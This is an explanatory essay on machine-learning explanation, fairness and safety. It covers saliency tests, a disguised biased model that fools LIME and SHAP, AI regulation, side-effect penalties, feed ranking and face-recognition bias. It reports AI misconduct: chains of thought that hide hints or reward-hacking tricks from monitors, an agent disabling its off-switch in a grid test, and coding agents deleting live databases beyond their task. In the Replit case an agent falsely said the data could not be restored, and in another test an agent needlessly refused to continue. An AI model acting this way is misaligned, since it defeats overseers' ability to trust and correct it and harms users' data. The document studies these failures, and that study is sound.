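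In the first test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, either layer by layer until none of the training was left, or in one layer at a time with the others unchanged. A map that hardly changes when the parameters do can't be explaining what the network has learned. In a linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the explanation is the slopes w₁ and w₂, so changing the parameters changes the explanation. In the second test, they trained a network on randomly assigned labels, which left it no true pattern to learn, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

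Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). For a handwritten zero, most methods produced similar maps whether the network had learned from real or random labels. The maps still looked convincing because they traced the outline of the zero, which a simple edge detector could do without any classifier. The numerical and visual comparisons sometimes disagreed. For some methods, a similarity measure detected a difference between the two maps that people could hardly see.

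*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that part of the failure came from the test pictures. A picture of a handwritten digit on a black background has only one thing to highlight, so a good map and a useless one look alike. The researchers made pictures containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the right object for each network and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation, one of the methods that did badly in 2018, passed this test, as did the plain slopes.

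This reply limits the original result but doesn't overturn it. The researchers accept that a map that doesn't depend on the model is no use for explaining it. Their own test shows only that a method can tell two objects apart when the correct answer is obvious, and nobody knows what the correct map would be for an ordinary photograph.

Saliency maps are also vulnerable to attack. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) that a tiny change to a picture could move the highlighted region without changing the classification. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues made a map display almost any image they chose.

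### A biased model that passed as fair

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a company that wanted to deceive an auditor could exploit the artificial cases that both methods create. Varying the entries on a form at random produces odd combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and a second classifier can learn to recognise them.

Researchers built a system to fool LIME and SHAP, two tools for explaining a model's decisions, by combining a racist model with a harmless one. The system decided real people's cases by race alone, but used a harmless feature for cases that looked artificial. LIME and SHAP rely largely on artificial cases, so they mostly measured the harmless model. One test used records of criminal defendants in Florida who had been scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. LIME correctly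 identified race as the main factor when it tested the biased model alone, but named the harmless feature once the second model was added. SHAP was harder to fool, though race often fell in its ranking too.

*SHLIME* (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and tried combinations of the two methods as a defence. Some combinations detected the bias substantially more often than either method alone. This helps against this particular disguise, but the history of defences against adversarial examples suggests withholding judgement until someone designs a disguise that targets the combination. An auditor with a sample of real decisions can also test for bias more directly by comparing refusal rates between groups, without using an explanation method.

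Counterfactuals can mislead auditors too. In a 2021 paper, Slack and other researchers trained models for which the counterfactual search suggested equally demanding changes to two groups. When the researchers slightly altered the input data, the search found much easier changes for one group.

### When explanations disagree

Explanations can go wrong even when nobody is dishonest. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what they do when two methods give different reasons for the same decision, and 84% had met the problem in their daily work. The researchers also compared methods on several datasets and found that they often differed on which features mattered most, in what order, and whether they counted for or against a decision. The data scientists had no principled way to choose between methods, and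 many went with the one they liked best.

Even though the loan model's formula is completely known, the "main reason" for a refusal can change depending on which group's average the bank uses for comparison. The model is a weighted sum, so a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's entry and that average.

| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Effect of income | Effect of debt | Main reason |
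|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $30,000 | $20,000 | −4.0 | −2.0 | Low income |
| Applicants who only just passed | $12,000 | $28,000 | −0.4 | −1.2 | High debt |

Both rows are correct. One explains why this applicant scored below the average, and the other explains why the applicant missed the threshold. Some disagreements between methods arise because they answer different questions like these, and disappear once the question is clear. But a report listing "top factors" rarely states the question.

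*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adding a term to the training loss that penalises a model when two explanation methods disagree about it. Developers can then choose how much agreement they want. But two methods may share the same flaw, so their agreement doesn't show that either is faithful to the model. The paper doesn't take a side on the value of such explanations and treats them as one of several signals for finding faults in a model, which seems about right. LIME did help students notice that a classifier was relying on snow, but its output would need to be much more reliable to prove to a regulator that a model is fair.

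### Would a simpler model do?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explaining opaque models is the wrong aim when a decision can seriously harm someone. Her 2019 paper is called *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it gives the wrong account for the other 10%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in.

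Rudin also rejects the common belief that simple models are less accurate. COMPAS may use more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin describes a model, learned from the same Florida records, that predicts a new arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

It predicts no arrest for everybody else, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check it by hand and will notice if a clerk has typed in the wrong number of offences. In a long secret calculation, such a mistake may go undetected. (Whether a court should use age and sex in this way is a separate question, but at least everyone can see that the model does.)

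Rudin argues that a dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. A 2018 competition gives this some support. The credit-scoring company FICO supplied data on home loans and invited teams to build an opaque model and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a transparent model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones.

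Most of this evidence comes from tables, where each column already means something. Photographs and text have no such columns, and neural networks handle them far better than any short list of rules. For some tasks, such as answering a customer's letter, nobody has a rule list that works. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that show which training examples a new picture resembles, but these still rely on a neural network to judge the resemblance.

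Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) questioned whether supposedly simple models are easy to understand. A weighted sum with thousands of terms is as hard to take in as a network, and a shorter one may use columns transformed beyond recognition. Even short models don't always help people make decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a transparent model with two features were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much information.

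That finding gives reason to doubt that a loan officer would catch errors just by looking at the formula. It doesn't weaken Rudin's other reasons, since an applicant or a court can still check a simple model afterwards. Her case is strong for loan decisions based on a form, and a bank that chooses an opaque model should show how much accuracy it gains. Rudin accepts that good simple models can take more effort to build, and she points out that a company can't easily charge for a rule that fits on an index card.

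### Do language models report their real reasons?

A language model can describe its reasoning in words. This reasoning trace, or *chain of thought*, is predicted text like the rest of the model's output, and it may leave out factors in the calculation that produced the answer.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two 2023 studies that tested whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues put superficial cues into the prompt, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. For example, if a model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, a researcher can change the 68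 to 78. A model that relies on its written steps should now answer 418. If it still answers 408, something other than those steps produced the answer. Models often kept their original answers after such changes.

A correct answer after a planted mistake could also mean that the model noticed the mistake and corrected it without saying so. Parcalabescu and Frank object more generally that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how it works inside.

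#### Anthropic's hint experiments

In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six types of hint included a user's remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, a file whose metadata contained it, and a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a system.

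If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using the hint, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. For the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41% and 19%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

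Training models to get more answers right made their accounts more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. The team also trained models in six settings where they could score highly by using a trick instead of doing the task. The models learned to use the trick in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

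Models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints and published the results as *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a model needed several steps to use a hint, its written reasoning nearly always showed that it had done so. A chain of thought is therefore more likely to reveal a complicated plan than a simple bias. That is reassuring for someone watching for sabotage but not for a loan applicant, because a model can be biased against a surname without working through any steps.

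#### Newer measurements

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Some models answered "yes" to both or "no" to both, and justified each answer with a different argument. GPT-4o-mini showed this pattern in 13% of the pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written-out thinking in 0.04%. Models trained to reason at length generally did better, though none was entirely faithful.

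*Lie to Me* (2026) extended the hint experiments to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. When a hint changed an answer, the least faithful model mentioned the hint 39.7% of the time, and the most faithful, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, mentioned it 89.9% of the time. This rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Models least often mentioned hints that relied on consistency with an earlier answer, at 35.5%.

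Deciding whether a passage "mentions" a hint requires judgement, and comparisons between studies with different judges are unreliable. These higher figures are therefore not good evidence that models have become much more honest since Anthropic's study. A related paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), judged the same reasoning in three ways and got averages of 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%, with some models changing places in the ranking. *Lie to Me* also cites work that distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which depends on whether the text includes everything a reader needs, as a model can omit the factor that mattered without writing anything false.

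*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the thinking text of open models with their final answers. In 55.4% of the cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, the thinking text referred to the hint but the answer did not. The answer almost never referred to a hint that the thinking text left out. Anyone who reads only the answer, as customers must when a company hides the thinking text, will therefore miss much of what the model disclosed.

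### Looking inside the model

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can look for evidence in its internal values. The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from those values. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) used probes to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct, which a model's text doesn't always reveal. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model used it.

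Researchers can test whether an internal value affects a model's output by changing that value and seeing whether the output changes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined that the last digit was 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which is correct but was not the method it had used.

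The technique gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts could take hours of work. It also analyses a simplified replacement for the model, which may differ from the original. For now, reading a model's internals can expose a false explanation in a case that experts have time to study, but it can't provide reasons for every refused loan.

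### What explanation does the law require?

Courts and legislators already require explanations of automated decisions, although there is no dependable method for producing them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit insufficient. A court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had breached the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by failing to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the EU's highest court what the company had to provide.

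The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, summarised in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Providing the algorithm alone is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. By that standard, even the bank's three-parameter formula would need an accompanying explanation. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

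Companies can't refuse simply by invoking trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. (One reason companies resist is that explanations can help someone copy the model.)

#### Article 86 and its uncertain start

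Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, also gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

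Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, interprets this to mean that the GDPR takes precedence wherever it covers a case. A contribution published by AlgoSoc likewise predicts that Article 86 will remain secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 may matter most when an employee makes the final decision based on a model's output, since the GDPR right concerns automated decisions.

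The right in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act formally appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the start date given in the Austrian Social Ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025). The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act still became generally applicable on 2 August. The amendment postponed the part that classifies systems as high-risk and sets most of the duties for them, to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not name it among the postponed provisions.

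An applicant may have trouble using the Article 86 right. It covers only high-risk systems, and a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems in use before those rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Read literally, the exemption could leave a private bank's existing credit model outside Article 86 for years. The GDPR right has no such gap, so it is safer to rely on for now.

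Enforcement is uncertain too. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and Article 86 is not on it. Member states set their own penalties for other breaches. BEUC wants official guidelines that would have companies explain significant decisions without being asked and give reasons when they decline.

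#### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have a narrower but more definite duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, with no exception for models too complicated to explain. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), these must be the principal reasons and must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored".

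Regulation B includes sample forms that list typical reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's circular warned lenders against simply choosing the closest reason on the form. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the circular's statement that a lender fails to comply if the listed reasons "are not the factors actually used". The law firm Covington's *CFPB circular on AI credit denials at odds with existing law* (2023) argues that the bureau went further than the law allows. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender name a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to credit. Covington argued that the circular demanded extra detail for such unexpected factors and contradicted the bureau's own earlier guidance.

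The CFPB's web page for the circular now carries a notice that its content has been archived. The basic duty doesn't depend on the circular, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The bureau amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but none of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns refusal notices. (One of them removes a test for discrimination.)

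Lenders still have to decide which reasons are the principal ones. Under the official commentary, a lender using a scoring system may compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just passed. In the loan example, these two comparisons gave different main reasons for the same refusal. That form had only two entries, so the bank can list both as reasons. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so on a form with 50 entries, the choice of comparison can determine which reasons the applicant is given.

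## Why do systems do damage that nobody asked for?

A system can do harm because its designers left something out of the goal they gave it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If its designers reward it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its path.

A *side effect* is a harmful change that a system makes because its objective leaves out the thing it changes. In *reward hacking*, by contrast, the system exploits a flaw in the objective and scores well without doing the job. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its camera, but a designer who inspected the office would soon notice. A robot that breaks a vase while delivering a box has still done its job, so a designer who checks only the delivery will miss the damage.

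### Why an omitted object counts for nothing

Suppose a robot moves on a floor with two rows of five squares. It starts at one end of the front row and earns 10 points for reaching the other end, minus 1 point per step. A vase stands between two squares of the front row, and the robot breaks the vase if it goes straight ahead. The detour through the back row takes two more steps.

| Path | Steps | Score | Score with a penalty of 3 for lost options |
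|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead, breaking the vase | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Detour | 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |

Without a penalty, the robot scores more by breaking the vase. The objective has no term for the vase, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the robot would break the vase to save even one step. With the penalty, it scores more by leaving the vase intact, as it would with any penalty above 2.

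A penalty for broken vases wouldn't protect the room's walls, electrical sockets or furniture, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues instead suggest a general penalty for disturbing the environment. They expect unplanned changes to be harmful on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

### Two penalties for lost options

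*Relative reachability* measures how many situations an agent can no longer bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R(x, s) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus a penalty of β × d, where β sets the penalty's strength.

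The robot can stand on any of ten squares with the vase whole or broken, which makes 20 states. At first it can reach all of them. Once the vase is broken, it can never again reach the ten states with a whole vase, so d = 10/20 = 0.5. With β = 6, this gives the penalty of 3 shown in the table, and the designers didn't have to mention vases to get it.

*Attainable utility preservation* uses goals instead of states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave an agent a set of extra, randomly generated goals and had it learn how well it could achieve each one. The penalty for an action is how much it changes these abilities compared with doing nothing. Random goals can help because breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the ones the designers forgot to specify. In one test, five random goals were enough.

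This penalty applies to gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve almost any goal better than one about to be shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling it.

### How well the penalties work in tests

Turner and colleagues tested their penalty for side effects on five small grids, each of which allowed a different side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. With the penalty, an agent that planned ahead using a perfect model of the grid avoided all five side effects, but a version without such a model still disabled its off-switch. An agent with no penalty avoided only two.

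These grids had few states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for building or removing certain cells but nothing for leaving the green cells alone. The researchers measure side effects by how much the agent disturbs the green cells.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied attainable utility preservation to this game with just one extra goal, which the software derived from random exploration. The table compares the resulting agent with the same kind of agent trained without a penalty.

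| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, with more green cells around | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The method therefore reduced damage on every task, but only by a quarter on the last one. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state protected green cells better in some of the static tasks. But when new cells appeared at random, it usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward. In tests on the levels the agents had trained on, side effects tended to increase when training covered more levels.

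### Compared with what, and how strongly?

Both penalties need a baseline, and each obvious choice can produce odd behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two problems below in small grids. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses the third.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible |
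| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back so that it breaks after all |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent opens the front door to go shopping and gains nothing by closing it, although the wind may knock over a vase |

Doing nothing isn't always safe either. If an agent driving a car on a motorway stops steering, the car will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the agent's actions are compared with that crash, it would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

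The penalties can also make an agent too passive. In the five grids, Turner and colleagues scaled theirs so that the penalty for losing every option was exactly λ, the weight they had chosen. Reaching the goal gave the agent 1 point but ended the game, which removed every other option, so the net reward was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task. In SafeLife, agents stopped moving when the penalty weight was high enough.

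Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good weights may be so narrow that one adjustment takes the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents and adjusts the weight during use, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after a safe one. This can keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen limit, but somebody has to detect each one after it has happened.

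Exact relative reachability is also hard to compute in large environments because it compares every state with every other. The robot and its vase require 400 comparisons, but an environment with a billion states requires about 10¹⁸. Attainable utility preservation avoids this calculation. However, neither method can tell good changes from bad ones without some information about what people value. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The penalty might favor a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a large amount of harmless oxygen.

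### What a feed promotes when it ranks by engagement

Social media companies rank posts largely by predicting what each user will engage with. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. An angry reply counts as engagement even if the user didn't want to see the post. Showing users such posts is closer to a side effect than to reward hacking, because the engagement is real, although engagement is also a poor measure of what users want.

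*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets the algorithm chose, and the other contained the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated the tweets in random order. The figures below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings in the chronological feed varied.

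| Users' ratings | Algorithm compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The algorithm therefore promoted angrier political tweets that users said they wanted less. The comparison feed came from accounts the users had chosen, so their choice of accounts can't fully explain the difference. The effects were modest, and because the study captured single moments, it doesn't show that the feed had a lasting effect on anyone's views.

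Later studies of the same platform, now called X, had broadly similar findings. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study of 715 users in which the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which users in the United States were randomly assigned a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative, but had no significant effect on dislike of the opposing side. Earlier experiments that switched off Meta's algorithms had found no political effects.

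Asking users what they want only partly solves the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because the new feed dropped tweets from the other political side. The feed showed about as much hostility towards the reader's opponents as before. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative ranking methods on Facebook, X and Reddit, and found significant effects on polarisation and users' experience. Platforms can evidently change the objective, but those that earn money from engagement have a reason not to.

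### Agents that delete too much

A company can filter a chatbot's harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email has already acted. Prompt injection can cause such damage, but agents also cause it without being attacked.

The best-known case involved Replit, a company whose AI agent builds and runs software for its customers. In July 2025, the agent destroyed more than 1,200 records in a customer's live database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, reported that he had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

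*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and a similar one from 2026, in which an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased the live database of the company PocketOS. The backup was on the same storage volume, so the agent erased that too. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026).

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups recovered only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). Two later cases are less certain. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, too fast for anyone watching to prevent much of it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly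 deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* attributes the loss of months of work to an agent with access to the production server.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, so it has an interest in a high number. To judge how risky agents are, we would also need to know how many tasks they completed safely.

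### How often agents exceed their task

Qu and colleagues call an action *overeager* if the user's request did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it changes something or reads sensitive data. In one controlled test, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth holds the only copy of some passwords still in use. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the passwords.

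The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took overeager actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. The rate for OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, was 0.2% to 4.5%. Every scenario contained a trap, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

The wording of the request mattered too. In a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code's rate of overeager actions was zero when the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to touch and 17.1% when it did not. Qu and colleagues conclude that tests which spell out the limits measure whether an agent can follow a list, not whether it can work out the limits for itself. Users may still benefit from writing clear limits, but they cannot list every important file.

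Other benchmarks from 2026 also found that a high success rate can hide damage:

- Agents in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) completed 95.1% of coding tasks but did so without harm only 37.0% of the time. In roughly 58% of runs, then, an ordinary test would have recorded a success and missed the damage. The tasks were designed to expose such harm.
- *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Unauthorised side effects occurred in 15.2% of runs overall and in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests. An ambiguous request might be to email Sam when the address book contains two people called Sam. The worst model's rate was 4.7 times the best model's, although they completed similar shares of the tasks.
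- In *ScopeBench* (2026), agents did 30 security exercises that they could complete only by leaving the permitted area. Models of nearly equal ability differed considerably in how often they stayed inside it. Real tasks usually offer a permitted route, so these violation rates are an upper bound.

### Confirmation, backups or a more careful model?

A company can make an agent less likely to do damage, or make the damage easier to undo. Suppose the agent tidies folders 1,000 times a year and deletes something valuable 5% of the time. Each loss costs $20,000, so the yearly cost is $1 million. A model that makes a fifth as many mistakes would cut that to $200,000. Keeping the old model and restoring each loss from a backup for $200 would reduce it to $10,000.

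The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, and someone has to check that it works. At PocketOS, the agent could reach the backup. Ordinary software can also move deleted files to a folder they can be recovered from, or give the agent a password that opens only the test database.

However, no backup can recall an email or make leaked data secret again. In *ClawsBench* (2026), agents shared entire Google Drive folders without checking what was in them. Asking a person first can prevent this, and the results for OpenHands suggest that it works. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took overeager actions in 1.1% of runs there, but in up to 27.7% in other products. The products differ in other ways, so confirmation may not explain the whole gap. A user who has to approve hundreds of harmless steps will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask only about actions that are hard to reverse.

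Learned caution still matters, because software that enforces permissions can't detect that an old file holds the only copy of a password. Qu and colleagues found differences of up to 15.9 percentage points between models within a single product. But caution can also stop a model from doing its task, as it did for the agents that stopped moving in SafeLife. In *ClawsBench*, GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 runs after it saw a warning that authentication was disabled, although the warning was just part of the simulated service. In another product, the same model continued working after the same warning.

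## How does a model come to discriminate?

The robot in the earlier example broke the vase because its score had no term for the vase. Similarly, the loss used to train a loan model has no term for whom the model's mistakes affect, so training can produce a model that makes most of its mistakes about one group. An attacker could cause this deliberately by poisoning the training data, but it is usually unintended. The data may include too few people from the group, record unfair decisions about them, or measure the wrong thing.

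### Too few examples of some people

Suppose a bank has records of 950 majority and 50 minority borrowers, and that income and debt predict repayment differently in the two groups. Training must produce one of two rules.

| Rule | Correct for majority | Correct for minority | Correct overall, 950 and 50 | Correct overall, 500 and 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| B | 80% | 95% | 80.8% | 87.5% |

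Training on the bank's records produces rule A, which gets 40% of decisions about the minority wrong. With equal numbers from each group, training would produce rule B. A more flexible model could learn a separate rule for each group, but it would have only 50 examples to learn the minority's rule from.

The best-known study of such gaps, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets could hide a problem because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin types. The table gives the error rates.

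| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people photographed but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Testing by sex alone or skin type alone would have understated the gap. Microsoft's program, for example, was wrong about 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people.

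Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the result, since the African parliaments' pictures varied more in pose and lighting. They used the South African pictures, which were of consistent quality and included people of many skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in these pictures and no one else.

The study measured the gaps but could not establish their cause, because none of the companies disclosed its training data. Skin colour can't be the whole explanation, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned ones. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the training data.

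### Face recognition and false matches

Face recognition software compares two photographs, calculates a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. It can fail to match two photographs of the same person, or wrongly match photographs of two different people.

A 2019 study by NIST, the US standards agency, tested face recognition programs on 18.27 million images. It found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches often differed by less than a factor of 3. False matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people.

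Large gaps remain. *Face Recognition*, a presentation by a NIST scientist (Grother, 2026), gives results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm falsely matched pairs of different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 1,550 for pairs born in Ghana, or 15 times as high, and about 1 in 1,600 for pairs born in Vietnam. Other algorithms may have smaller or larger gaps.

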